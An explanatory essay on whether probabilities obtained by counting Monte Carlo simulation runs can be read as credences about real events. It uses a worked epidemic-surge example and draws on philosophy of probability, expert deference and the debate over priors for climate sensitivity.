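# When probabilities from simulation models can be read as credences about real events

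## What a simulation's probability counts

A simulation model is a computer program that imitates some part of the world, such as an epidemic or the climate, by working through a set of equations step by step. Scientists first used such programs in meteorology and nuclear physics just after the Second World War, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), and they have since spread to epidemiology, economics, engineering and many other fields. Most of these models need numbers that nobody knows exactly, so modellers often run the model thousands of times, with different values for these numbers each time, and count how often some event happens. If a levee fails in 580 runs out of 1,000, the modeller reports a 58% probability of failure.

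The modeller's probability comes from a count of simulation runs, and each run is a calculation. What we can infer from the count about real levees depends on how the modeller set up that calculation. A weather forecaster uses the same wording to announce a 58% chance of rain, so people naturally read both numbers as advice on how strongly to expect the event.

### The parts of a Monte Carlo study

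A model's *parameters* are the numbers someone must set before it can run, such as the growth rate of an epidemic. Its *structure* is everything that stays the same while the parameters vary: the equations, the causal links they describe, and whatever the modeller left out. Omissions belong to the structure because they affect every run alike.

When nobody knows a parameter's value, the modeller gives it an *input distribution*, a probability distribution from which the computer draws a value for each run. *Propagation* means running the model on many such draws, which turns a distribution of inputs into a distribution of results. The *share of runs* is the fraction of runs in which a stated event occurs, weighted if some runs count more than others.

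Propagation usually works by random sampling, known as the *Monte Carlo* method. Carnegie Mellon University's statistics handout *Approximating Probabilities and Expectations by Repeated Simulation* (2024) traces the modern method to the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1935 simulated the behaviour of neutrons with pencil, paper and tables of random numbers. In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam realised that the new electronic computers could do this work. He and John von Neumann developed the idea under the code name "Monte Carlo", which their colleague Nicholas Metropolis took from the casino in Monaco.

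Measurement science has written the procedure down with some care. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide that the International Organization of Legal Metrology publishes, divides the work into formulation, propagation and summary. For the forecast of an event, the steps come to this:

1. State the output and the event exactly, for instance "more than 10,000 cases by day 50".
2. Decide which quantities the output depends on, and write the equations that link them.
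3. Give each uncertain parameter an input distribution, or a joint distribution to parameters that depend on one another.
4. Choose the number of runs, and draw a set of parameter values for each.
5. Run the model once on each set and record the result.
6. Divide the number of runs in which the event occurred by the number of runs.

Only the first three steps, the formulation, require knowledge of the subject. As OIML points out, the model and the input distributions already determine the distribution of results, and the computer just approximates it. Even ten thousand runs, which can look like ten thousand observations, contain no evidence about the world beyond what the modeller used in choosing the equations and the ranges.

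### An outbreak in 10,000 runs

Suppose an infectious disease has reached a city, with 100 cases on day 0. In the model, cases grow exponentially, reaching 100·exp(rt) after t days, where r is the growth rate per day. Nobody knows r, so the modeller uses a uniform input distribution from 0.05 to 0.15, which treats every value in that range as equally likely. The hospitals can cope with 10,000 cases. If the number exceeds that by day 50, the disease overwhelms them.

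At the lowest growth rate in the range, 0.05, the city has about 1,200 cases on day 50, and at the highest, 0.15, it has about 181,000. Cases reach 10,000 on day 50 when 100·exp(50r) = 10,000, which gives r = ln(100)/50, or about 0.0921. Hospitals are overwhelmed in every run with a higher growth rate and in no run with a lower one. The interval from 0.0921 to 0.15 has a length of 0.0579, and the whole range has a length of 0.10, so hospitals are overwhelmed in about 58% of runs.

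Hospitals have used simulations of this kind. During the COVID-19 pandemic, *Locally informed simulation to predict hospital capacity needs during the covid-19 pandemic* (2020) applied Monte Carlo runs to a standard epidemic model to predict when three hospitals would run out of capacity. The model moves people day by day from susceptible to infected to removed. *A forecasting tool for a hospital to plan inbound transfers* describes a spreadsheet that takes in the current number of patients, daily arrivals and lengths of stay, and reports the probability that each of six wards will exceed its capacity. Models like these rarely allow the logarithm shortcut, so the modeller has to sample.

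Sampling adds its own error. If a computer draws 10,000 values of r, one batch might give 57.4% and the next 58.3%, instead of the exact 57.9%. The typical size of this error is the standard error, which the Carnegie Mellon University handout derives as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the exact share and n is the number of independent runs. Here it is √(0.579 × 0.421/10,000), or about 0.0049, which is about half a percentage point. Reducing it to a tenth of that, about a twentieth of a percentage point, takes a hundred times as many runs, or a million, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n.

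Rare events need more runs than common ones to keep the error small relative to the share. A standard error of one tenth of the share requires about 73 runs when the share is 58%, and almost 100,000 when it is 0.1%.

More runs shrink only this error. With unlimited runs the share settles at 57.9%, even if real epidemics don't grow exponentially for fifty days or this disease's growth rate lies outside the range 0.05 to 0.15. If the modeller had stopped the range at 0.12, the share would have settled at 40%. Spreading the draws evenly over the doubling time instead of the growth rate would give yet another figure. A margin of half a point around 58% therefore describes the precision of the arithmetic, though readers can easily mistake it for uncertainty about the epidemic.

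### Ignorance and randomness

In this model, the growth rate r fully determines the number of cases on day 50. The only randomness is in how the computer picks r, and it corresponds to nothing in the city, where the disease has a single, unknown growth rate. The entry on simulation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. If you drop many small objects at random onto a square with a circle inscribed in it, the share that lands in the circle will be close to π/4. π is a fixed number, and the randomness is only part of the method used to calculate it.

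Some quantities do vary by nature. In the levee example from *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025), the highest water level of the coming years is a random variable, which engineers describe with a probability distribution for extreme events. The levee's capacity to withstand a given level is fixed, but the engineers do not know it. Uncertainty about the water level is called *aleatory*, from the Latin for dice, and uncertainty about the levee's capacity is called *epistemic*, from the Greek for knowledge.

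More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty. Recording more rolls of a die, for example, won't tell anyone how the next one will fall. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025), which uses the die example, adds that new predictors in a modified simulator may reduce aleatory uncertainty. A more detailed model may partly explain what another model treats as chance.

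Chance can considerably affect how an epidemic turns out. *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty* (Penn, Laydon and colleagues, 2022) presents a model in which each infected person infects a random number of others at random times, so epidemics with identical parameters can turn out differently. Penn and colleagues applied the model to the 2003 outbreak of SARS in Hong Kong. With transmission at the upper end of what the data allowed, the possible outcomes ranged from early extinction to an epidemic more than six times as large as the real one. For the first weeks of COVID-19 in the United Kingdom, the model allowed for more than four times the deaths that occurred. They write that most assessments of infectious disease risk consider only uncertainty about parameters, and so understate how bad an epidemic could get. But each real epidemic happens only once,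 as they acknowledge, so the sixfold figure is a result of their model and is subject to any faults in it.

A *chance inside one run* is the probability that a model with fixed parameters assigns to a random event. It is easy to confuse with a share of runs across uncertain parameters, since both can be 58%. In the outbreak above, r is unknown but determines growth exactly, and 58% of the draws of r end badly. In a second version, r is known but infections happen at random, and 58% of repetitions with that r end badly. A good study of the growth rate would move the first 58% to 0% or 100% but leave the second unchanged.

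The difference also matters when planning for more than one city. Suppose the same disease, with the same r, reaches ten identical cities at once. If the 58% comes from ignorance of r, the disease will overwhelm hospitals in all ten cities or in none. If it comes from random infections, and the outbreaks run independently, a health ministry should plan for overwhelmed hospitals in about six. The ministry cannot tell which case applies from the 58% for one city alone.

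*Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification* (2011) observes that Monte Carlo and similar techniques require a suitable distribution for each uncertain quantity, whether its uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic. The computer then samples all the distributions in the same way, so the method doesn't force anyone to find out which kind of uncertainty a quantity carries. Yet *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) argues that the distinction helps determine what the results of a risk assessment can legitimately represent.

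### Credence

The remaining sense of probability is a *credence*, a person's degree of belief that something is true, from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). The mathematician Bruno de Finetti, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), defined it by a price. For example, if a ticket pays one dollar if the hospitals are over capacity by day 50 and nothing otherwise, a person with a credence of 0.58 considers 58 cents the fair price and would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket for that amount. As odds, that is 58 to 42, or about 1.4 to 1 in favour.

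She need not place the bet, or even approve of betting. Money only stands in for whatever she values, since a dollar means more to a poor person than to a billionaire. Comparison with coin flips can also make the number intuitive. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, where a 25% probability expresses the confidence one would have in getting two heads from two flips. A credence of 0.58 is then slightly more confidence than one would have in heads on a single flip.

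The betting definition matters in practice because, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey observed, every decision is in a sense a bet. For example, the manager of one of the city's hospitals might consider opening an overflow ward that costs $1 million now and saves $2 million if the surge comes. On those figures alone, the ward is worth opening if her credence in the surge is above 0.5, so she should open it at 0.58 but not at 0.4.

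For this purpose, it doesn't matter how much of the manager's uncertainty is ignorance and how much is randomness. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) illustrates this with a coin that may or may not be fair. Doubt about whether the coin is fair differs from doubt about how it will land, but for someone who cares about only one toss, the two combine into uncertainty about that toss. The manager's credence about the hospitals likewise reflects all her uncertainty, including her doubt about whether the model is any good.

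The share of runs reflects only what the modeller chose to vary. It obeys the mathematical rules of probability: it never falls below 0, the shares of mutually exclusive events add up, and all the runs together make 1. But that is little reason to call it a probability, because lengths divided by a total length obey the same rules, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on probability notes, and nobody mistakes them for probabilities on that account. In the outbreak example, the 58% is itself the length of one stretch of a number line divided by the length of another.

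Still, people often adopt a probability from another source as their own credence, and often they are right to. Someone who trusts the local forecaster, for example, may adopt the forecaster's 0.1 probability of rain tomorrow. Whether to do the same with a simulation's probability depends on the simulation's inputs and structure, the event it counts, and what else the reader knows. The manager deciding whether to open a ward has to judge whether the simulation's 58% should be her own credence that the surge will come.

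## What must hold for a share of runs to be a credence

The manager could, in principle, work out her own credence in the surge. For each possible growth rate, she would ask how confident she would be of the surge if she knew that rate was correct. She would then average her answers, weighting each by how likely she thinks that rate is. The simulation also averages over growth rates, but it uses the modeller's weights and the model's probabilities. The two averages will agree if the modeller's weights match hers and the model's probabilities match her answers.

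### Two averages and the gap between them

Write E for the event the reader asks about, K for everything she knows, and θ (the Greek letter theta) for the model's parameters. By the law of total probability, her credence in E is

P(E|K) = ∫ P(E|θ,K) p(θ|K) dθ

The vertical bar means "given". The function p(θ|K) spreads her credence over the possible parameter values, P(E|θ,K) is the credence she would have in E if she also knew θ, and the integral takes the weighted average. The simulation computes

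S = ∫ g(θ) q(θ) dθ

Here q is the input distribution and g(θ) is the model's output for the input values θ. In the outbreak model, g is 1 for growth rates that take the city past 10,000 cases and 0 for the rest. If a model includes random events, g(θ) is the probability that the event occurs in a single run with inputs θ, and it can take any value from 0 to 1.

Now subtract S from her credence, and add and subtract ∫ g(θ) p(θ|K) dθ, which is the share the model would have given with her weights instead of the modeller's. Rearranging gives

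P(E|K) − S = ∫ [P(E|θ,K) − g(θ)] p(θ|K) dθ + ∫ g(θ) [p(θ|K) − q(θ)] dθ

The first integral measures how far her credence differs from the model's probability once the parameters are fixed. It takes the difference at each θ and averages these differences with her weights. The second integral keeps the model's probabilities and changes only the weights, so it measures the difference that comes from how the parameters are weighted.

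When both integrals are zero, the share of runs is her credence. Four conditions together guarantee this:

- The *input condition*: the input distributions, with their dependence on one another, match her own credences about the parameters.
- The *structure condition*: given the right parameter values, the model gives the right outcome or the right chance of it.
- The *event condition*: the event counted in the runs is the event she is asking about.
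- The *evidence condition*: she has no further evidence about the outcome that the model leaves out.

If the input condition holds, p and q are the same function, so the second integral is zero. The other conditions make the first integral zero by ruling out three reasons her credence given θ might differ from the model's output: the model is wrong, its output concerns a different question, or it omits something she knows.

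Suppose the manager is sure that the growth rate r is no higher than 0.12 and considers every value from 0.05 to 0.12 equally likely. With her weights the model gives 40%, so the second integral is minus 18 percentage points. When a model gives a definite yes or no for each parameter value, this integral is the weight she puts on the bad values minus the weight the modeller puts on them. Her credences about r could therefore be distributed quite differently from the modeller's and the integral would still be zero, provided that both put 58% of the weight above 0.0921.

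The event being counted can change without anyone noticing. The threshold of 10,000 cases depends on an assumption about how many patients need beds. If patients turn out to need them half as often, the hospitals can cope with 20,000 cases, and 44% of the same runs exceed that number.

In the version of the outbreak where infections happen at random and everyone knows that r is 0.1, a typical run has about 740 cases on day 20 and about 15,000 on day 50. If the real city has been lucky, with only 300 cases on day 20, the same growth rate takes it to about 6,000 by day 50. A manager who has seen the day-20 count should therefore give the surge a much lower probability than the model's day-0 figure, even if the model is perfect. In the version without random infections, the count would instead be evidence about r, and she would use it to revise p.

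The conditions ensure only that the number matches the reader's own beliefs, which helps her little if she is badly informed. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) examines the related problem of learning parameters from data. The usual guarantee that such inferences perform well over repeated samples holds only if the analyst's starting distribution is the one that really generated the parameters. Otherwise, there are always false hypotheses to which the analysis often gives high probability. A disease with a single fixed growth rate has no such generating distribution, so satisfying the input condition makes 58% the manager's honest credence but does not make it reliable.

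### The outbreak with restrictions

In the outbreak model, cases grow unchecked for fifty days, but real cities close schools and ban gatherings. Suppose the manager accepts the modeller's distribution for r but, whatever r is, has a credence of 30% that the city will impose restrictions that keep cases below 10,000.

For growth rates below 0.0921, the model's output and her credence in a surge are both 0. For higher rates, the model's output is 1 and her credence is 0.7. The first integral is therefore −0.3 × 0.579, or about −0.17, and the second is zero. Her overall credence in the surge is 0.7 × 0.579, or about 41%. This is below the 50% at which opening the overflow ward becomes worthwhile, so she should no longer open it.

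Assuming that her credence in effective restrictions is the same whatever r is simplifies the calculation, but she need not believe it. A city may well act sooner against a fast epidemic. If her credence rises linearly from 10% just above the threshold to 50% at the top of the range, it still averages 30% over the bad growth rates, and the result is again 41%.

The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because errors can cancel. For example, a second manager also gives restrictions a 30% chance but thinks r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.08 and 0.15. With her weights the model gives 83%, and multiplying that by her 70% credence in no restrictions gives 58%, the same share the modeller reported. She can therefore use the modeller's number even though she violates two of the conditions. But she would be unwise to rely on it for long, because if the mayor announces tomorrow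 that there will be no restrictions, her credence should rise to 83% while the modeller's report stays at 58%.

### Deferring to the model

Few people check conditions like these before they believe a weather forecast. *Expert deference as a belief revision schema* (Roussos, 2020) describes someone who opens a weather app and is surprised to see a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. She has no views on hurricanes in London and doesn't know how the forecasters work. It seems reasonable for her to adopt 30% as her credence. Philosophers call this *deference*, and some define an expert as someone whose probabilities one would adopt just from learning what they are.

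Gallow, in *Local and Global Deference*, writes the rule as an equation. With C for your credence and A for any proposition,

C(A | the expert's probability for A is n) = n

The best-known rule of this form is David Lewis's Principal Principle, which treats the objective chance of an event as the expert. Lewis proposed it in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, where he considers a coin that has a displaced centre of mass and has come up heads in 86 of 100 tosses. Someone who is still sure that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50% should have a credence of 50% in heads, because this evidence bears on the outcome only through the chance.

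Some evidence does not work that way. In an example from *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance*, a reliable crystal ball shows you that a fair coin will land heads. Your credence in heads should then be close to 1, although the chance is still 50%. Philosophers call such evidence *inadmissible*. Gallow explains that, for experts in general, evidence is admissible if you should still defer to the expert after acquiring it. The evidence condition applies the same restriction to models. The manager's knowledge of the mayor's plans is inadmissible for the same reason as the crystal ball's evidence, though it is less conclusive.

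If infections are random and the model represents them correctly, the chance within a single run is a fair candidate for a real chance, and by the Principal Principle the manager should adopt it as a credence. A share of 58% that comes from ignorance of the growth rate r combines the model's equations with somebody's opinion about r, so a manager who adopts it defers to whoever chose the range from 0.05 to 0.15. That may be reasonable, because an epidemiologist who has studied the disease probably has better-founded credences about r than a hospital manager, and the manager can satisfy the input condition by adopting them.

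Roussos ties the case for deference to calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If it rains on 30% of the days for which a forecaster announces a 30% chance, you know from the announcement how often to expect rain. Deferring to an imperfectly calibrated forecaster is an idealisation, but often still a good policy, because a layperson rarely knows in which direction the forecasts err and would do worse on her own. Many simulations, however, concern events that occur only once, and Roussos notes that frequencies are of no use for these.

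The manager could also take the orthodox Bayesian approach and treat the model's report as evidence. Suppose her initial credence in the surge is 20%, and she considers a report of 58% twice as likely if the surge is coming as if it is not. Her odds then rise from 1:4 to 1:2, and her credence becomes 33%. Roussos objects that this requires her to have opinions in advance about every report that any expert might make, and that it gives too much influence to a starting credence she formed in ignorance. Both objections have force in the hurricane case, but less for a manager who knows her own city and has some idea of what the model omits.

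You can defer to an expert without adopting the expert's probabilities as your own. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes that you defer to an expert when you would rather have any decision made on the expert's opinions than on your own. It also allows for deference on only some questions, as when you trust a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out your old bananas. *Local Trust* gives a case in which Alice forecasts rain better than you do and announces 75%, yet your best estimate after hearing her is 70%. You would rather bet on her probabilities than on your original ones, but you do better still by combining the two. In a comment on the post, one of its authors gives a more extreme example in which Alice only ever says 60% or 40%, but it always rains after the first and never after the second. Anyone who knew this would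 find her forecasts useful but would be wrong to adopt them unchanged.

The manager is in a similar position. If she had to choose between her initial 20% and the model's 58%, she might well choose 58%. But she can start from 58%, allow for restrictions and arrive at 41%. An expert who heard about the likely restrictions could make the same correction herself, which is a reason for more caution in deferring to a simulation than to a person. All the runs assume the model's equations, so none represents the possibility that those equations are wrong.

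### Conditioning on a false model

A more cautious reading is that 58% is the credence one should have *given the model*, which makes no claim about how good the model is. But everyone knows the outbreak model is false, because no epidemic grows at a perfectly constant rate for fifty days. Textbooks define the probability of an event E given a model M as the probability that both are true divided by the probability of M. If M is certainly false, this is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

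The input distribution has the same problem. Vassend (2018), in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, shows that the axioms of probability require you to give a hypothesis probability 0 if your background knowledge entails that it is false. Yet scientists routinely give such hypotheses positive probabilities. Vassend's main example is a simple formula that links the air pressure in a tropical storm to its maximum wind speed. The formula rests on physically impossible assumptions, so no choice of its parameters gives the true relationship. Similarly, linguists who draw family trees of languages assume that a language splits instantly and that the two branches never come into contact again, though they know this is false.

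*Information vs. Uncertainty as the Foundation for a Science of Environmental Modeling* (2017) argues that probabilities over a family of models have no connection to real uncertainty, because the family is itself a model and just as false as its members. Adding more models to the family does not help. Sprenger (2019) points out in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference* that adding the hypothesis "none of the above" does not help either, because that hypothesis would receive all the probability and leave none for ranking the others.

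Sprenger's own solution starts from Frank Ramsey's remark that people who argue about what will happen if H is true add H hypothetically to what they know and argue on that basis. We can say that the probability of two sixes in two throws of a fair die is 1/36 even if no perfectly fair die exists, because we suppose a world that contains one and ask what to expect there. Sprenger extends this to every probability in a model, including those of the parameters. The probability of a parameter value is the credence we would have in it if we supposed that one of the model's hypotheses described the system fully and correctly. We don't divide by the probability of M to get this credence, so it is defined even if that probability is zero.

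On this account, the 58% in the outbreak example is a credence about an imaginary city where cases grow exponentially. Supposing exponential growth determines the outcome for each growth rate, but not how likely each rate is. Sprenger accepts that rational people may assign different probabilities to the rates.

Dethier (2023), in *Supposition and (Statistical) Models*, replies that there are two ways of supposing something, and that Sprenger's argument requires both at once. One way is to add the supposition to what we already know. We know that someone shot Kennedy, so if Oswald didn't kill him, someone else did. The other way is to let the supposition override what we know. If Oswald *hadn't* killed Kennedy, probably nobody would have. The same distinction applies in climate science. If humans are not responsible for global warming, something else must be, and we should look for signs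 of a brighter sun. If humans *had not been* responsible, there would have been no warming to explain.

The manager can run into this ambiguity too. Suppose she knows that her city always imposes restrictions when the wards begin to fill. If she keeps that knowledge and supposes that exponential growth continues undisturbed, she has to infer that the restrictions failed. That is more likely with a very infectious disease, so her credence shifts towards high values of r. If she instead imagines a city that would never have imposed restrictions, she has no reason to change her mind about r. The modeller presumably has the imaginary city in mind. As Dethier observes, one cannot keep all of one's knowledge while supposing a model that contradicts it, so some of that knowledge has to be set aside. The resulting credence suits a world other than ours, and it is unclear why it should guide anyone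 here.

The two philosophers differ less than this suggests. Sprenger warns against simply adopting a model's probabilities, and compares the modeller to an engineer who calculates a cannonball's path without air resistance and then has to use judgment to correct for it. Dethier remarks that if this is Sprenger's view, the important facts are those about the particular model and its target, and the theory of supposition hardly matters. This seems right. The conditional reading is always available, but it doesn't answer the manager's question. To draw a conclusion about her own city from the imaginary one, she has to estimate the first integral, the average difference between her credence and the model's probability.

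*Probability Models in Statistical Data Analysis* (2020) similarly recommends provisionally reading the results as if the model were true, while keeping in mind that many other models fit the data as well.

Another solution is to stop requiring that the probability or the model be true. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, which selects some features of a situation and turns them into a number. Even roulette odds depend on which features are ignored. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted where the ball would land better than those odds did, and used it successfully in casinos. On this view no probability is the true one, and probabilities from a false model have the same status as those from any other source.

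Höltgen argues that probabilities are worth acting on because, over some set of cases, they add up to the number of events that occur. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes you one unit of annoyance and getting caught in the rain without one causes three. It is then worth carrying one whenever the forecast probability of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts add up to the number of rainy days, both over the days you carry the umbrella and over the days you don't, the total annoyance you calculate in advance will exactly equal the total you suffer. The proof does not require the forecaster's model to be true.

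This account requires a set of cases, but the hospital manager has only one epidemic. Höltgen acknowledges that with a few grave decisions, we can't expect the probabilities to sum to the number of events that occur, and that good past performance then gives only some reason to trust the next prediction. Even the ten cities that share one unknown growth rate would not be enough, because ten forecasts of 58% sum to 5.8 surges, while in the model either all ten cities have a surge or none do. The account explains how a false model could earn trust over many separate outbreaks. Without such a record, the manager has to judge the model by its structure and inputs.

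### The "true value" of a parameter in a false model

The input condition requires credences about the parameters, which presupposes that the parameters have true values. But if an epidemic does not grow exponentially, it is unclear what its true growth rate would be.

Suppose the true growth rate starts at 0.12 per day and falls steadily to 0.06 by day 50 as people become more careful. The city then has about 9,000 cases on day 50, just below the threshold. The rate averages 0.114 over the first ten days, and a model that uses that value throughout predicts about 30,000 cases on day 50. A constant rate of 0.09 would give the correct number. Either value could reasonably be called "the growth rate", but only 0.114 is above 0.0921, so only a model that uses it predicts the surge.

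Fitting the model to more data does not settle which is meant. Gelman and Shalizi (2010) explain in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that updating a false model on data tends to concentrate credence on the parameter values that best approximate the distribution of the data. Those may not be the values that predict best. If several fit equally well, credence can keep switching between them forever.

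Vassend suggests reading the probability of a parameter value as the probability that it is closest to the truth among the values considered. The right measure of closeness depends on the purpose. An engineer who designs a building to withstand storms wants to keep the largest error in wind speed small, and may rule out lines that someone with a different aim would favour. Vassend argues that this reading is equivalent to Sprenger's, because any ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth also ranks imaginary worlds by their similarity to ours. *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities* (2022) agrees with the basic idea but finds that the technical details need correction. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) applies a looser version of this reading to whole models, taking a model's probability as the probability that it is the most useful in the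 family.

Vassend says that the hypothesis "r is 0.09" cannot simply be replaced with "0.09 is the best value of r", because the second statement does not predict anything. Knowing which constant rate is best, in some sense, does not tell you how many cases there will be on day 50. This is a serious obstacle to updating a model on data, since the calculation needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis. It is less serious for the manager. "0.09 is the best value" can be true of a real epidemic, so she can have an ordinary credence in it and a credence in the surge given that it is true, and the average in her formula still makes sense. Whatever the statement fails to predict becomes part of the difference between her credence and the model's output, which the first integral already measures.

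She must use one meaning of r throughout. If r is the growth rate of the first weeks, she can learn about it from early case counts, and the chance of later restrictions belongs in the first integral. If r is the constant rate that gives the right number on day 50, the model's result is correct by definition and the first integral is zero. But her credences about r must then allow for restrictions, which puts the same 17 points in the second integral. Her credence is 41% either way. It is a mistake to mix the two meanings, as happens when an epidemiologist supplies a range for early growth and the modeller uses it as a range for the average over fifty days.

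## Where the input distributions come from

The modeller in the outbreak example drew growth rates evenly from 0.05 to 0.15. The manager needs to know why the modeller chose that distribution before she can treat it as her own credences. Some input distributions come from measurements, some from fitting a model to past data, and some from expert judgment. Others cover every value the modeller thought possible. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, similarly divide the data for AI risk models into experimental, historical and expert data, and find no settled method for combining them.

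### Measurements and past data

Suppose epidemiologists have measured the growth rate of this disease in twenty other cities and found an average of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across cities. If the manager has no reason to think her own city is unusual, a bell curve with that average and spread is a sensible credence about its growth rate. It would also be reasonable for anyone else who trusts the measurements and knows nothing more. With this input distribution, the model gives a 65% chance of a surge.

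The modeller has to use the spread between cities, 0.02, rather than the uncertainty in their average. With twenty cities, that uncertainty is about 0.02/√20, or 0.0045, and the epidemiologists may well report it as their standard error. A modeller who uses it as the spread gets a probability of 96%, which would be right for a city known to be exactly average, but the manager's city could be faster or slower than average.

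Many parameters are impossible to measure directly, so modellers run the model over a past period and see which values reproduce what happened. Bayes' rule turns the comparison into a distribution:

p(θ|data) ∝ p(data|θ) p(θ)

The *prior* is the distribution the modeller starts with. The *likelihood*, p(data|θ), is the probability of the data if the parameter values θ are correct. Their product, rescaled to total 1, is the *posterior*, which is the input distribution for forecasts. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), a survey of climate science for the world's governments, describes studies that do this with hundreds or thousands of simulations of past climate. Each simulation uses different parameter values, and simulations that agree better with the observations get more weight.

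A posterior is the credence of someone who held the prior it was computed from, accepted the likelihood and then saw the data. If the manager's prior was different, her posterior should differ too, unless the data are strong enough to make the difference negligible.

### Expert judgment

When data are scarce, modellers ask experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the structured way of doing this to the Delphi method of the 1960s, in which experts answer in several rounds and receive anonymous feedback between rounds. Later versions give more weight to experts who have performed better.

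*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) uses a variant in which each expert gives four numbers for a parameter: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a confidence that the truth lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers and then revise them. Letting experts state their own confidence, rather than asking for a fixed level such as a 90% interval, is meant to reduce overconfidence. The intervals express only the expert's epistemic uncertainty about a parameter, not how much the quantity varies from case to case.

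A distribution elicited from an expert represents that expert's credences, but a combination of several experts' distributions may not represent anyone's. Suppose one epidemiologist is sure that the growth rate is below 0.09 and another is sure that it is above 0.10. If half the draws come from each, 50% of runs end in a surge, although neither expert thinks the probability of a surge is 50%. A manager who trusts both equally and has no view of her own can adopt 50% as her credence. If she knows that one of them badly misjudged the last two epidemics, she should give that expert's distribution less weight.

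Jackson and colleagues report that experts struggle to give informed judgments without earlier data to calibrate on. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may overestimate the risk of the kind of failure that has recently been in the news.

### Why a flat range is not neutral

Modellers often have no measurements or experts to consult, so they draw values evenly from a range wide enough to be safe. This follows the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility the same probability if you have no reason to favour any of them. For a die, each face gets 1/6. But a growth rate varies continuously, and an even draw that looks neutral under one description of it can favour some values under another.

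Epidemiologists often describe growth by the doubling time, which is ln(2)/r. Growth rates from 0.05 to 0.15 are the same thing as doubling times from 13.9 down to 4.6 days. Someone who thinks in proportional changes might prefer the logarithm of r. All three descriptions cover exactly the same epidemics, yet an even spread gives three different shares:

| Draws spread evenly over | Range | Surge if | Share of runs |
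|---|---|---|---|
| growth rate r | 0.05 to 0.15 per day | above 0.0921 | 58% |
| logarithm of r | −3.00 to −1.90 | above −2.38 | 44% |
| doubling time | 4.6 to 13.9 days | below 7.5 | 31% |

An even spread over doubling times has a density in the growth rate r proportional to 1/r², so it puts nine times as much weight near 0.05 as near 0.15. The manager should open the overflow ward if her credence is above 50%. She would open it if she used the first line of the table and leave it closed if she used either of the other two, and her ignorance gives her no reason to prefer any line.

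A flat range also rarely expresses anyone's credence. Someone whose credence it did express would consider a growth rate of 0.149 just as likely as 0.10, and 0.151 impossible.

Precise data can make up for a badly chosen prior. Suppose early case counts give an estimated growth rate of 0.10 with a standard error of 0.02. A prior spread evenly over growth rates then gives a probability of 66%, and one spread evenly over doubling times gives 49%, so the choice of prior still determines whether the ward opens. If the standard error is 0.005, the probabilities are 94% and 93%.

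### Climate sensitivity

Climate scientists had this problem with *equilibrium climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Observations had not ruled out high values, so estimates depended heavily on the prior. *Constraining climate forecasts* (Frame, Booth and colleagues, 2005) compared the results of different priors. According to the IPCC, a prior spread evenly over sensitivity gave a 5–95% range of 1.2 to 11.8°C. The range narrowed to 1.2 to 5.2°C with a prior spread evenly over the *transient response*, the warming reached at the moment of doubling if carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year.

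Forster and Gregory's study of satellite data is even closer to the outbreak example. They estimated the climate feedback parameter, which measures how strongly the planet sheds extra heat as it warms. Sensitivity is inversely proportional to this parameter, just as doubling time is to growth rate. Their original analysis, which in effect used an even spread over feedback, gave a sensitivity between 1.0 and 4.1°C. When the IPCC restated the result with an even spread over sensitivity, the range became 1.2 to 14.2°C.

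Frame and colleagues proposed always spreading the prior evenly over the quantity one wants to estimate. The climate scientist James Annan objected that this rule contradicts itself. In his *comment on frame et al* (2006), a single measurement puts some positive quantity X at 2, give or take 0.5. X is above 3 exactly when X⁴ is above 81, but the probability of this event is 2.3% with an even spread over X and 7.8% with an even spread over X⁴.

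The rule does no better for the hospital. The manager wants to know the number of cases on day 50, which ranges from about 1,200 to 181,000 in the model. If draws are spread evenly over that range, 95% of them exceed 10,000. If she had asked for the logarithm of the number of cases, the rule would again have put 58% of draws above 10,000 cases.

Another proposal is to derive the prior from the data's precision. Lewis (2014), in *Paper justifying AR4’s use of a uniform prior for estimating climate sensitivity*, reanalysed the 2005 study with a "noninformative" prior, designed to influence the result as little as possible, and got a median of 2.4°C. According to Lewis, a uniform prior over sensitivity raises that median by almost 50% and nearly triples the upper bound. Lewis also found a mistake in the original calculation. In a 2014 correction to the 2005 study, Frame and colleagues accepted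 this and raised their upper bound under the uniform prior from 11.6 to 14.5°C, but maintained that their central point about the importance of priors still held.

Lewis, a critic of the IPCC's choice of priors, makes a good case that the flat prior distorted the estimates. It is less clear that anyone should adopt the alternative as a credence. Lewis says that such a prior isn't meant to represent knowledge about sensitivity, and concedes that most climate scientists would call its shape ridiculous. It is meant for working out what one study shows on its own. Annan argues that people who use these estimates want to know what to believe given *all* the evidence, and a prior for that purpose has to include what scientists already knew.

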